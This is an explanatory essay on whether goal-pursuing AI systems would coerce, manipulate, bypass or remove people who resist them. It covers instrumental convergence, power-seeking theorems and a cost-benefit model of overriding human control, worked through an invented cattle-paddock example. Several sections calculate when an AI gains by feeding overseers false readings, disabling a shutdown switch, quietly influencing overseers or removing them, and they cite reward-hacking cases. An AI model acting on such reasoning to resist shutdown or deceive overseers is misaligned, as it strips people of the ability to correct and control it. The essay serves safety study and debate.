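# Coercive Control and the Removal of Resistance by Optimising Machines

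## Optimising machines, resistance and the ways to overcome it

An optimiser is a system that, in effect, chooses whatever scores highest on some measure. Examples include chess programs and the software that plans a delivery firm's routes. Some optimisers work among animals and people who can lower the score by refusing, escaping or switching the machine off. Since at least 2008, writers on the safety of artificial intelligence have argued over whether pursuing a goal gives a machine a reason to overcome such opposition and, if so, what it would do. The most extreme possibility in this debate is coercive control, a sustained pattern of surveillance, threat, isolation and regulation that takes away a person's practical freedom to refuse.

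### Goals without feelings

In *AGI-08 Talk*, on the basic drives of AI, Omohundro (2009) described an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish some goal, whether engineers built it from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, requires only that the system's behaviour come close to maximising some function, whether programmers wrote that function down, training instilled it or it emerged. *The ground of optimization* defines optimisation physically, as part of the world moving predictably towards a small set of target states from many starting points, and continuing to do so when something disturbs it. A ball settling at the bottom of a bowl probably meets that definition, so the narrower sense, of a system that chooses among options by score, is more useful here.

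It can be hard to tell which score a machine uses to make its choices. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) distinguishes the criterion that a training process uses to select a system from the criterion that the finished system uses to select its own outputs. The two can differ, and the finished system may have no such criterion, because training may not produce an optimiser. Reading the training code therefore isn't enough to tell what a machine optimises for, if anything.

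A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues because it helps with something else. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagines an artificial mind whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. This mind would not value its survival for its own sake, but it would have an instrumental reason to survive, since it can count more sand if it does. The same would be true of a mind that made paperclips or calculated the digits of pi. This is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental ones.

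None of this requires the machine to have an urge to overcome resistance. Bostrom objects to the word "drive" for this reason, remarking that people file their tax returns without having a drive to file them. Similarly, Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* points out that everyone on an aeroplane has a ticket, but it would be silly to infer that they all enjoy buying tickets.

Resistance is anything another agent does, or could do, that lowers an optimiser's score by refusing, evading, opposing or overriding it. The resister needn't know that a score exists. A heifer who pushes through a fence to reach longer grass is resisting a machine that keeps cattle in. To the machine, she differs from a fallen tree mainly in that her next move depends on what she wants. The machine needn't be malicious to be dangerous. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone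 Dies*, attributes the danger to indifference, because a system with strange goals can threaten people without wishing to harm them. Showing that a machine has no hostility, or no feelings at all, is therefore poor evidence that it will leave a resister alone.

### Five responses to resistance

Suppose an animal or a person can comply or refuse, and chooses whichever looks better. A machine that would score higher if they complied can do roughly five things, which differ in how they affect those two options.

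- **Giving way** leaves both options as they were. The machine accepts the lower score or changes its plan.
- **Bargaining** makes compliance better for the resister.
- **Coercion** makes refusal worse for the resister, usually through a conditional threat.
- **Manipulation** changes what the resister believes or wants, by means that bypass or degrade its judgement.
- **Removal** takes away the ability to refuse, or makes refusal ineffective.

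A machine can remove resistance by killing the person who resists, but locking a door is often enough. Clark describes a less obvious method, bypass, in which a machine rearranges its work so that reaching its goal doesn't depend on anything under human control. People still have their switch, but using it has no effect.

Some of the listed categories are hard to separate. Whether an inducement is an offer or a threat depends on the starting point. Extra feed is an offer to a cow that has good pasture. If the machine has first shut her off from the pasture and feeds her only when she stays put, the same feed is closer to a threat. Manipulation can be similarly hard to tell from honest persuasion. Clark distinguishes them by asking how an overseer came to leave the machine alone. If she kept her full power to intervene and an accurate view of the machine's conduct, and decided that she had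 no reason to step in, that is trust. If the machine had degraded her information, her options or her ability to act with others, Clark calls it capture. Nobody touches the switch in either case, so watching the switch alone can't distinguish the two.

### Aiming at defeat and merely causing it

A machine can also defeat a resister without aiming to. Moral philosophers have long studied the difference between harm caused deliberately and harm caused as a side effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes the principle that a person may sometimes cause serious harm as a foreseen side effect of something good, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that good.

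*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) applies the distinction to artificial agents. An agent intends an outcome if it desires that outcome or if the outcome is useful for achieving something else it desires. In one example, a robot surgeon operates to save a patient, but the operation kills the patient. The robot did not intend the death, because it neither desired the death nor found it useful for saving the patient. On this account, intention depends on the agent's own beliefs about cause and effect. Lawyers also recognise a broader notion, indirect intent, which includes side effects that were almost certain to follow.

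Suppose a machine delivers hay with a noisy tractor, and the noise frightens the herd away from the gate, so fewer animals get out. The fright is a side effect, because the machine would still deliver the hay without it. But if the machine starts running the tractor beside the gate at dusk with no hay to deliver, because its model of the farm now links noise to fewer escapes, the fright has become a means of keeping the herd in. The machine would stop these evening runs if the cattle went deaf.

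In an intermediate case, a machine could pick up the dusk habit without representing frightened cattle at all, because training strengthens whatever behaviour came before a good score. Arbital notes that a system can reach much the same end by repeating policies that succeeded as by reasoning about consequences. Which of these the machine does makes no difference to the cattle, but it matters quite a lot for predicting what the machine will do on a different farm.

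### The paddock

The following example and its numbers are invented. A machine scores points for keeping cattle in a paddock. It can wait for strays to wander back, put out better feed, fit collars that give an electric cue near the boundary, or dispose of the animals that break out. The third column gives the score for each option after subtracting the machine's own costs. In the last column, the designers deduct 20 points for harm from both the collar and disposal scores.

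| What the machine does | Kind of response | Score | Score after the harm charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | Giving way | 70 | 70 |
| Better feed | Bargaining | 80 | 80 |
| Electric cues | Coercion | 93 | 73 |
| Disposal | Removal | 85 | 65 |

Without a penalty for harm, cues score 13 points more than feed, so the machine selects cues. The penalty makes it select feed instead, without making it any kinder. Any penalty above 13 points would have had the same effect.

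Before the harm charge, disposal beats waiting by 15 points, and the machine still doesn't choose it. Arguments that some drastic act "would help" a machine can easily overlook this. To show that an optimiser will remove a resister, one has to show that removal beats every alternative open to the optimiser, not just inaction. Arbital gives the example of a traveller who could get to San Francisco by paying 20,000 dollars for a seat, when someone else is selling one for 400.

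A well-meant repair can also lead the machine to choose something worse. If the designers forbid the collars but put no penalty on disposal, disposal has the best remaining score, 85. The machine then gets rid of the animals that break out, which is worse than collaring them. Applying the 20-point penalty only to cues has the same result. After a patch, the new top-ranked option may be whatever most resembles the behaviour that the patch ruled out. Arbital calls this general pattern the nearest unblocked strategy.

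The outcome also depends on what the score counts. If it counts cattle inside the fence, every animal disposed of is a loss. If it counts the *share* of the herd inside the fence, disposing of an animal that keeps escaping can raise the score. With nine cattle in and one out, the score is 90 per cent, and without the escaper it is 100 per cent. Real systems have found gaps of this kind. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent rewarded for keeping down the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, which put a bucket over its head and stopped watering.

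### The farmer

A farmer who can switch the machine off has an override, a standing ability to stop, limit or redirect it. This makes her a potential resister even on days when she does nothing. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, argues that a machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play chess while it is off. The same reasoning applies to a machine whose goal is to keep cattle in.

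The farmer's ability to switch the machine off can have the same effect as the harm charge, without anyone changing how the machine is scored. Without the charge, cues score 93, disposal 85 and feed 80. Suppose the farmer hates the collars and disposal equally, and that if the machine uses either, there is a one in four chance (another invented number) that she switches it off at once and it scores nothing. The expected score falls to about 70 for cues and about 64 for disposal. She has no objection to feed, so it stays at 80 and is now the highest-scoring option.

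With the farmer in place, the machine can score at most 80. Without her objection it could score 93, so it gains from any way round her that loses it less than 13 points. The same five responses are available as before, but now they are directed at a person. The machine can give way and put out feed, bargain with her (perhaps by proposing a weaker cue that she would accept), threaten to open the gates if she goes near the switch, send her false readings that show a calm herd, or disable the switch.

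These can lower the score too. If the farmer catches an attack on the switch half the time and responds by using the switch, the expected score is 46.5, even if the attack itself takes nothing off the score. A false reading she cannot check might take almost nothing off the score and nearly always succeed. In this paddock, false readings threaten the farmer's control much more than any attack on the switch does, though different numbers would reverse that.

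All of this assumes that every intervention lowers the machine's score, which may not be true. If collars sometimes misfire and drive cattle out, and the farmer usually notices, her switch raises the expected score and the machine has a reason to keep it working. Clark therefore limits the argument to agents that place no value on human correction, either for what it reveals or for the errors it catches. A machine can also have a goal that it achieves by letting itself be switched off. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, proposes systems whose only final goal is to be shut down, with barriers to shutdown that are removed once the system has finished its work for people.

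### Where the views part

Three views compete over what to expect from more capable machines.

One view is that almost any fixed goal gives a machine a reason to remove resistance. Omohundro (2008) argued that a chess robot built without special precautions will resist being turned off, even though nobody programmed it to, because of the nature of goal-driven systems. Bostrom applied the argument to a machine calculating pi, which in many situations would have reason to "eliminate potential threats to itself and its goal system", and noted that human beings might be among the threats. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that a superintelligence will prefer plans in which other agents make few or no relevant decisions. Clark argues more cautiously that a wide class of goals gives a machine a reason to weaken the override, but that whether it complies, makes itself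 indispensable, uses influence or resorts to removal depends on what it would have to give up for each.

Thorstad argues that something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Showing that removing resistance would be useful to a machine therefore doesn't show that the machine would do it, let alone on a catastrophic scale. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes an intermediate position. It finds some truth in instrumental convergence, but argues that the idea often yields no prediction, because in many situations no option clearly gives more power than another. The prediction is firmer for agents that have near-absolute power within reach.

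A third group thinks that resistance can disappear even if no machine aims to remove it. Clark attributes this position to Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that people could keep their formal authority while ordinary competition makes it ineffective. For example, the farmer's switch could still work, but any farm that used its switch would go out of business.

Much of the disagreement is about what training produces. Omohundro's argument depends on the machine having a settled goal that extends into the future, and how far present systems have one is an open question. Thorstad's reply depends on the machine's actual goal including something like the harm charge, and on that charge being large, since a charge of 5 points in the paddock would have changed nothing. Even if both sides agreed on the goal, they could disagree about how much each method would gain or lose the machine, and in particular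 about when a threat gets more out of a resister than an offer or a retreat would. Coercion appears to have few drawbacks in the paddock, but cattle can't take legal action or coordinate with other herds, so a method that works against them may not work against people. If the competitive account is right, people could lose control even if a search for machines that aim at anyone's defeat finds none.

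## The view that almost any fixed goal gives a reason to remove resistance

Omohundro's 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives* opens with a chess-playing robot. He thought that without special precautions it would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines, copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. The drives he lists are self-improvement, rationality, preserving one's goals, guarding against counterfeit success (a high score without real achievement), self-protection, and the acquisition and efficient use of resources.

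The reasoning is the same as for the sand-counting mind, which has a reason to survive because it can then count more sand. It also has a reason to stop anyone from giving it a different goal, because it would then count less. Omohundro allowed for exceptions, and Clark quotes him as calling the drives "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro also passed on Carl Shulman's idea that an agent might deliberately add a term for revenge to its own goals so that others would believe its threats.

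Four years later Bostrom developed the drives into the thesis that some instrumental values raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. Philosophers have since challenged the inference from the first claim to the second. Bostrom's examples of such values are self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. People can obstruct nearly all of these, since they can switch a machine off or retrain it, and they own most of the land, energy and computers. This gives the machine a reason to take account of what people will do, but that falls well short of a reason to remove them.

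### Resources in someone else's region

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a mathematical model of the drive for resources. Their universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step the machine chooses an action in each region, and some actions are possible only if it holds certain resources, such as energy, matter or technology. The machine scores a plan by adding up the values it gives to the regions' final states, and it carries out the feasible plan with the highest score.

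A machine may be indifferent to one region, meaning that nothing that happens there changes its score. In the model, every optimal plan still takes resources from that region if two conditions hold. First, the region must offer what the paper calls a cheap lunch, a series of actions that returns all the resources it uses and brings in more. Solar panels are an example, since they take energy to make and later produce more than that. Second, the extra resources must make possible a plan elsewhere that scores higher than anything the machine could do without them.

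A further theorem extends the result to a machine whose score depends on the region's state, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the largest difference that state could make to the score. Suppose a machine loses at most 5 points by ruining a neighbour's meadow, and the hay from the meadow adds 12 points elsewhere. Every optimal plan then takes the hay. If the hay added only 4 points, the theorem would no longer apply. Similarly, the penalty for harm in the paddock example made a difference only when it was larger than the gain.

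The paper illustrates the theorems with a toy world, the Bit Universe, in which every region is a row of cells that are each 0, 1 or X. The machine can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain one unit of energy, which turns the cell to X permanently, or spend one unit to flip a 0 to a 1. It scores points for 1s and may weight some regions more heavily. In a small case, one region counts towards the score and contains four 0s, while people live in another region of four cells that doesn't count. If the machine leaves the people's region alone, it has to burn two of its own 0s to flip the other two, and it ends with two 1s. If it burns all four of the people's cells, it has enough energy to flip all four of its own 0s and ends with four 1s.

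Giving the people's region some weight doesn't protect it either. The machine then sets the cells there to 1 or burns them for use elsewhere, leaving at most one 0, regardless of the pattern the inhabitants prefer.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares agree with other writers that powerful machines would trade with people, because trade is useful for almost any goal, but only for as long as trading brings in more than taking. They don't accept that such machines would ignore people because resources are abundant elsewhere, as others had argued. Someone who expects a machine to leave people alone, they reply, has to show that stripping the Earth would use more resources than it yields. By their figures, each square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and living matter stores something like another 100 million.

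The condition on trade matters here because resistance makes it harder to take resources. The machine has a reason to trade with people who can burn the hay before it reaches them. The paper grants that trade may well be the machine's easiest option unless the machine is much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call their model simple and their proofs easy. The machine in the model has unlimited computing power to find the best plan, stands outside the universe it acts on, and encounters other agents only as part of an environment it can already predict. Regions affect one another only through the resources the machine holds, so nobody in a region stripped of resources can directly attack the machine's work elsewhere. Real people could, and a more realistic model would have to subtract the damage they did from what the machine gained.

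### Counting the goals that favour staying on

If a machine has four possible lasting outcomes, one of which is shutdown, and the values it places on them are independent draws from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to rank highest. Something other than shutdown therefore ranks highest under three quarters of goals. With 99 alternatives to shutdown, the share would be 99 per cent. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

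The argument uses Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. A reward function gives each state a number, and a discount rate, γ, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more reward.

The theorem doesn't need random draws, because it counts the ways of shuffling any single reward function's values among the outcomes. For example, the values 10, 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to four outcomes in 24 ways. If shutdown is one of those outcomes, it gets the 10 in six of them, and another outcome gets it in the other 18. In the theorem, "most" means that, whichever reward function one starts from, at least as many of its shuffled versions favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one. The larger set has to contain a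 copy of the smaller, which means that relabelling the states turns the smaller set into part of the larger. Shutdown usually meets this condition because a machine that is off stays in one state for good, and any other state in which the machine could stay will serve as the copy.

The paper's example keeps the rules of Pac-Man but changes what scores points. If the player goes left, a ghost catches them and the game enters a single "game over" state, while the other directions can still lead to thousands of lasting outcomes. Avoiding left is therefore optimal under most reward functions, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real scoring.

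Turner and colleagues also measure how much a state allows an agent to achieve. They call the measure POWER and define it as follows:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over many reward functions R, of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s) is the highest total reward that an agent with reward function R can collect starting from state s. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the starting state's reward, which the agent can't control, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that is off has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. Seeking POWER isn't always the best policy, and the paper includes an environment where it isn't for most reward functions.

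The shutdown result applies to agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. An agent that looks only one step ahead may have no tendency to avoid shutdown. The result also requires the agent to behave optimally in a finite world that it can fully observe, which trained systems rarely do. Clark cites later work that loosens these assumptions. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extend the result to a wider class of decision rules. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) argue, without an experiment, that an agent which has learned some goal consistent with its training will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Turner has since warned that trained systems don't necessarily optimise reward.

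Counting every shuffle equally is probably a bigger weakness, because people don't choose a machine's goal at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good reward functions, and add that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. The three quarters in the example is therefore a share of a list of possible goals, and it can be used to predict what a particular machine will do only if training picks from that list more or less at random.

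Even a machine the theorem covers may be able to avoid shutdown without conflict. The paddock machine can do this by putting out feed and giving the farmer no reason to switch it off. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but write that they don't yet formally understand whether or when seeking POWER disempowers anyone else.

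### Two agents on a grid

In 2022 Harris and Suo looked for an answer by experiment. Their two agents, a "human" and an "AI", are simple programs that move around a grid of squares. The human agent first learns the best way to collect reward while the AI agent moves at random. The experimenters then freeze the human agent's behaviour and let the AI agent learn the best response to it. This order represents a difference in speed, because people's behaviour would barely change while a fast enough learner adapted to it. They repeat the procedure for many pairs of reward functions and calculate the average value that each agent can expect from each combination of positions. That average, with the same adjustments as before, is the agent's POWER.

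When the two agents always had identical reward functions, their POWER was identical everywhere. When their reward functions were unrelated, their POWER was negatively correlated, at about −0.5 on a three-by-three grid. Positions that were useful to one agent across many goals tended to be bad for the other. Neither agent could block or push the other in this experiment, so they interfered only because each agent's reward depended on where both of them stood. Every move by the AI agent therefore changed which squares were worth reaching for the human agent.

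Harris calls this effect instrumental misalignment by default. The correlation between the two agents' goals had to reach about 0.2 before the correlation in their POWER rose to zero, though the 0.2 figure depends on how the experimenters mixed identical and unrelated goals.

An experiment in a maze of 31 squares came closer to showing removal. The experimenters added a rule that the agents could not share a square, so one could block the other. Among short-sighted agents, the rule made their interests less opposed, because both did better by keeping apart. But among far-sighted agents, the AI agent's POWER was highest when the human agent was in a dead-end corridor and the AI agent was close enough to shut it in. Being able to trap the other agent was useful for many goals, none of which had any built-in connection with the other agent's goals. The experimenters were surprised that this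 pattern appeared rather suddenly as they raised the weight on future rewards.

The human agent in these experiments never changes its plans after the AI agent arrives. It can't bargain, make threats or learn to keep out of the corridor. Harris describes the results as existence proofs from a small handful of several hundred experiments, with no systematic study behind them. The AI agent's behaviour before it learned anything also affected the results fairly strongly. POWER averages over goals, so a high value beside the corridor means that the option to block is useful on average, but doesn't show how often an agent with one particular goal would use it.

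### What an override costs the machine

The shutdown theorem concerns most goals and does not establish whether a given machine has one of them. Clark avoids counting goals and argues that if a machine has to keep running to achieve its goal, and treats every interruption as pure loss, the chance of an interruption lowers its expected score, as the farmer's switch did in the paddock. Clark calls this claim nearly analytic, meaning that it almost follows from the definitions. It is not entirely new, since Clark credits Thornley with an earlier theorem that agents meeting fairly mild conditions will often try to control whether anyone presses their shutdown button, even if they lose something by doing so. Clark adds a way of comparing what the machine could do about a possible interruption.

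Clark is the sole author of the paper, an August 2026 preprint. Panels of AI models criticised it over 45 rounds and supplied some of its wording. Clark states that this does not amount to peer review.

The cost of human override is

d = vL

where v is the probability that people intervene and L is the expected loss if they do. If the machine would achieve X\* with no interventions at all, it can expect X\* − d by complying. Let X\* be 100, v be 0.2 and L be 50. These numbers and the rest of the worked example are invented, because Clark declines to put figures on such quantities. Then d is 10, and complying is worth 90.

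Instead of simply complying, the machine could try to influence its overseers, make itself indispensable to them, or remove them. With probability q the attempt works, and the machine recovers an amount Δ of what the override was costing it. With probability p the attempt backfires and provokes an intervention that would not otherwise have happened, in which case the machine loses d′ where it would have expected to lose d. Otherwise the attempt fails unnoticed and nothing changes. The attempt costs c in every case. Averaging over the possible results and subtracting the value of complying gives

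R = qΔ − c − p(d′ − d)

and the attempt beats compliance if R is above zero.

Removal ends the risk of override completely, but the machine also loses whatever people were supplying, such as power, hardware and repairs. Clark calls this loss S, so for removal Δ is d − S. For simplicity, Clark also assumes that a failed removal is always noticed, so p is 1 − q.

| Attempt | q | Δ | c | p | d′ | R |
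|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence that people seldom notice | 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 0.02 | 60 | 1 |
| Influence that people notice more often | 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 0.1 | 60 | −3 |
| Removal of people who supply 30, free and certain to work | 1 | −20 | 0 | 0 | – | −20 |
| Removal by a self-sufficient machine | 0.95 | 10 | 2 | 0.05 | 90 | 3.5 |
| The same with a slightly lower chance of success | 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 0.1 | 90 | −1 |

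A machine that depends on people for inputs worth 30 points always ends up worse off by removing them, however easy removal would be. A self-sufficient machine gains 3.5 points from removal and only 1 from quiet influence, so it would choose removal. This is the most important case for the view, but it is quite fragile because the chance of success has to exceed about 91 per cent. At 90 per cent, the machine does better by complying. If it still relied on people for inputs worth more than about 3.7 points, removal would leave it worse off even with a 95 per cent chance of success.

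Much also depends on how likely people are to intervene. If the overseers have good reason to trust the machine and v falls to 0.02, the machine loses only 1 point to the override. The self-sufficient machine would then lose 5.5 points by attempting removal. Clark argues more generally that a well-behaved machine may have an incentive to weaken the override that is still too small to justify any action.

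The risk of detection, the risk of a severe response and dependence on human supplies all give a machine reason not to attempt removal, but it could reduce each of them first. It might persuade people to watch less closely, or find its own supply of power, and attempt removal later. Clark admits that the formula misses this kind of sequence because it compares single attempts. The formula also barely covers bypass, which puts the machine's work out of human reach. A successful bypass recovers the whole of d, but the machine must then use resources to supply itself. The threat of a severe response does little to deter bypass, because people can't punish a machine that is already out of their reach.

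The comparison doesn't list threats separately. A threat against overseers would presumably count as influence, since it makes them less willing to intervene, but p would probably be higher than for quieter methods because the person threatened knows about it. Clark notes that employees and firms face much the same calculation. They almost never remove their bosses or regulators by force, but they do lobby, withhold information and make themselves too big to fail. If machines resemble them, we should expect machines to quietly manage their overseers fairly often and to remove them very rarely.

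This argument applies to a machine that places no value on being corrected, but a machine that is unsure of its goal can have a reason to protect its off switch. Clark conjectures that training tends to produce machines that place no value on correction, but concedes that the present evidence is against this.

### A goal of human welfare

Clark's most distinctive claim is that giving the machine a better goal only partly solves the problem. If a goal can be achieved only when people exist and live well, the machine has no reason to destroy them, because doing so would reduce its score to zero. "Minimise human suffering" doesn't meet this condition, because an empty world satisfies it. Nor does a goal based on the number of smiles, since the machine might produce smiles without any people.

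The overseers are a different case because they are a very small part of the population whose welfare counts. They sometimes intervene for reasons that have little to do with that welfare, such as legal liability or political pressure, and this can lower a machine's score even when its welfare goal is a good one. The machine can make such interventions rarer by shaping what the overseers know and believe, without harming the rest of the population. Clark finds an early version of this in Asimov's fiction, where machines under a law against harming humans quietly limit human interference because they calculate that people will be better off.

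Manipulation may still harm the overseers themselves, and a welfare goal should count that harm. Clark calculates that if the goal simply adds up everyone's welfare, manipulating all the overseers reduces its attainment by a fraction μρ, where ρ is the overseers' share of the population and μ is the fraction of an overseer's own welfare that manipulation destroys (at most 1). Clark guesses, generously, that 20,000 people out of 8.1 billion oversee advanced AI, which makes ρ about 2.5 in a million. In the worked example, where full attainment is 100 points, the harm to overseers subtracts at most 0.00025 points, while quiet influence adds 1. To deter a campaign that gained even a thousandth of the goal, 400 times as many people would have to hold the override.

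Smaller populations change the result. In a town of 10,000 with 200 of its own residents as overseers, manipulating the overseers could lose the machine up to 2 per cent of its goal. That would be enough to deter the influence campaign in the example, which gains 1 per cent.

A welfare goal doesn't strictly forbid removing the overseers by force. A machine could seize control for everyone's good and look after the population very well. But force carries the same risk of provoking people as any other removal, so Clark treats the quiet methods as the more likely problem.

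Clark lists several conditions under which the argument fails. It fails if the goal forbids manipulating even one overseer, rather than only subtracting a little for it, as the goal above does. It also fails if living under an unaccountable machine counts as a loss to everyone, because the total loss then grows with the population. The penalty would be large for the same reason if the campaign had to mislead the general public. A machine that expected its overseers to catch its mistakes would also lose those corrections by manipulating the overseers. Clark leaves open how much such a campaign could gain, so the machine may have no incentive to run one. The remaining worry is that, in practice, designers tend to specify welfare in a form they can measure, and such a measure can easily leave out people's control over the machine.

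### Testing whether models can derive the argument

If the argument follows from a few premises, a capable machine might work it out unaided. Clark tested this on eight language models, one each from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai, xAI and MiniMax, and fixed the protocols and scoring rules before querying any of them. The study left out Anthropic's models because one of them was running it.

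Each model received only four premises: an agent has a settled goal, the goal requires it to keep operating, people can override it, and the agent sees no corrective value in an override. The model then had to say what follows. A full derivation had to show, without relying on what the goal was, that possible intervention lowers the agent's expected success and therefore gives the agent an instrumental reason to make intervention less likely or less damaging.

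In a pilot with one answer from each of eight models, none passed. The scoring was at fault because it required models to say explicitly that the goal's content made no difference, and they had no reason to say so. All eight inferred that an override would set back the agent's goal, and five inferred that the agent therefore had a reason to reduce that risk. The other three did not make the second inference because the brief described the override as outside the agent's control, so there seemed to be nothing the agent could do about it. Clark thought they were arguably right. The revised brief separated people's ability to intervene from their likelihood of doing so, and the revised scoring no longer required the explicit statement about the goal's content.

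The second run sought ten answers from each of eight models and received 79 of the 80. Of these, 76 said that being overridden would set back the machine's goal, 60 said that this gives the machine a reason to weaken the ability to override it, and 78 did not rely on what the goal was. Six models gave the full derivation in more than half of their answers. Clark had said in advance that at least six would have to do so to show that current models can derive the argument. OpenAI's model gave it in exactly half, mostly because it hedged the last step, and DeepSeek's gave it in four of nine, with several answers cut short. If the hedged sentences are read more leniently, all eight models gave the full derivation in more than half of their answers.

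This is reasonable evidence that current models can follow the argument when given the premises. But one premise is that the agent sees no value in correction, and whether real machines are like that is a large part of the dispute. It is also hard to tell whether the models derived the argument or remembered it. Only 11 answers showed any sign of recalling the literature, but seven of the eight models keep their reasoning hidden, and Omohundro's argument had been in print for 18 years. A single Claude model scored every answer and knew which model had written it. Clark makes no claim about what any of the models wants, or about what it would do if someone tried to switch it off.

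## The view that usefulness does not show pursuit

Bostrom's thesis about instrumental goals moves from what would help an agent to what the agent will probably do. Thorstad thinks that this step fails, and that its conclusion would be too weak to support fears of a catastrophe anyway. He separates three claims:

- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals.
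- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: those agents would probably pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

In his bank-robbery example, he hopes for a monthly salary but wouldn't rob a bank to get money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the stolen money would add 30 points to his total and that his concern for other people and the law would subtract 50. The money would be useful, but the robbery would leave him 20 points worse off. He also thinks most people would find ruling the world unappealing, even if they expected to succeed.

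Even Goal Realization needs some defence. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom needs an account of what it is to promote a goal, and doubts that existing accounts support a dangerous form of convergence.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) criticises the habit of picturing an intelligent agent as an optimiser with one overriding goal that determines all its instrumental goals. People are less consistent, which the paper considers an advantage because it helps them adapt to unpredictable circumstances. But an agent with several goals can still be an optimiser if it combines them into one score, as the paddock machine does when its designers penalise it for harm. Whether it declines a useful means then depends on how much weight each goal has in the score.

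### How wrong the goals would have to be

A system can have slightly wrong values and remain harmless. Thorstad gives the example of a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea. He describes two faults serious enough to matter. In catastrophic underweighting, the system gives far too little weight to people losing control. In rapid swamping, it could achieve so much of some other goal that the gain outweighs that loss.

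The paddock machine gains 13 points if it gets around the farmer's objection to electric collars. A 5-point penalty for disabling her switch would be underweighted, because it wouldn't stop the machine. A 20-point penalty would stop it, but if the same switch controls ten paddocks, the gain rises to 130 points and far exceeds the penalty.

People who expect such faults point to systems that training has already produced. Designers often reward a stand-in for what they want. One system was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. It was rewarded for the height of the top of the red brick, so it learned to stand the brick on end and let it fall. Another system learned to open chests with keys, but it came to collect keys for their own sake and, where keys were plentiful, ignored the chests.

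Thorstad replies that no known case comes close to the fault a catastrophe would require, and that many involve very simple systems. He thinks language models understand morality and instructions too well to make such crude mistakes. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. It refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. In an earlier version of the paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he calls the general mistake the wise fool problem, in which writers imagine a machine clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to grasp the reasons against doing so.

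GPT-4o's answer is weak evidence of how it would behave, because a model can state the reasons against an act and still perform it. Tests of what models do when someone obstructs them are more informative. Thorstad accepts that understanding a reason differs from acting on it, but he thinks that anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to argue that the machine will lack the motivation to act on the reasons it understands.

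His distinction matters more for removing people than for gaining resources. A machine can acquire a good deal of money or energy through trade without hurting anyone, so a moderate concern for people needn't prevent this. Removing someone who resists usually does hurt them, so the same concern could rule out removal while still allowing the machine to gain resources.

### Objections to counting goals

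The shutdown theorem of Turner and colleagues is a leading attempt to formalise the argument. It counts the shuffled versions of a reward function that favour staying on. Thorstad objects to what people infer from the theorem, not to its proof.

Thorstad first points out that the theorem concerns shutdown, whereas the argument for catastrophe needs a claim about disempowerment. A tendency to avoid shutdown would help explain why people couldn't turn off a machine that was already trying to disempower humanity, but not why it was trying to do so. He also finds little argument for Turner and colleagues' conjecture about accumulating resources at the expense of others. A machine could seek POWER to save the whales. An agent that wanted to keep its options open might even lose some by removing people, because it would have fewer others to interact with.

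In the case with four lasting outcomes, three quarters of goals favoured something other than shutdown. Thorstad next imagines that the designers replace shutdown with Dreamland, a set of nine connected states in which the machine only counts sheep. The machine can move freely among these states but can never leave them. Nine of the twelve lasting outcomes are now in Dreamland, so by the same counting argument three quarters of goals favour going there.

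If defenders of the theorem accept this result, they also have an easy way to make machines harmless. They could instead say that a sensible machine would value all nine states about equally, since the states hardly differ. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer, but it abandons the assumption behind the counting, that any outcome could have had any other outcome's value.

The defenders have a partial reply. The things a working machine could bring about, such as paperclips, a count of the sand or a full paddock, differ much more from one another than the sheep states do. If we group similar outcomes, most groups may still require the machine to stay on. But the grouping needs a justification, and the theorem doesn't provide one.

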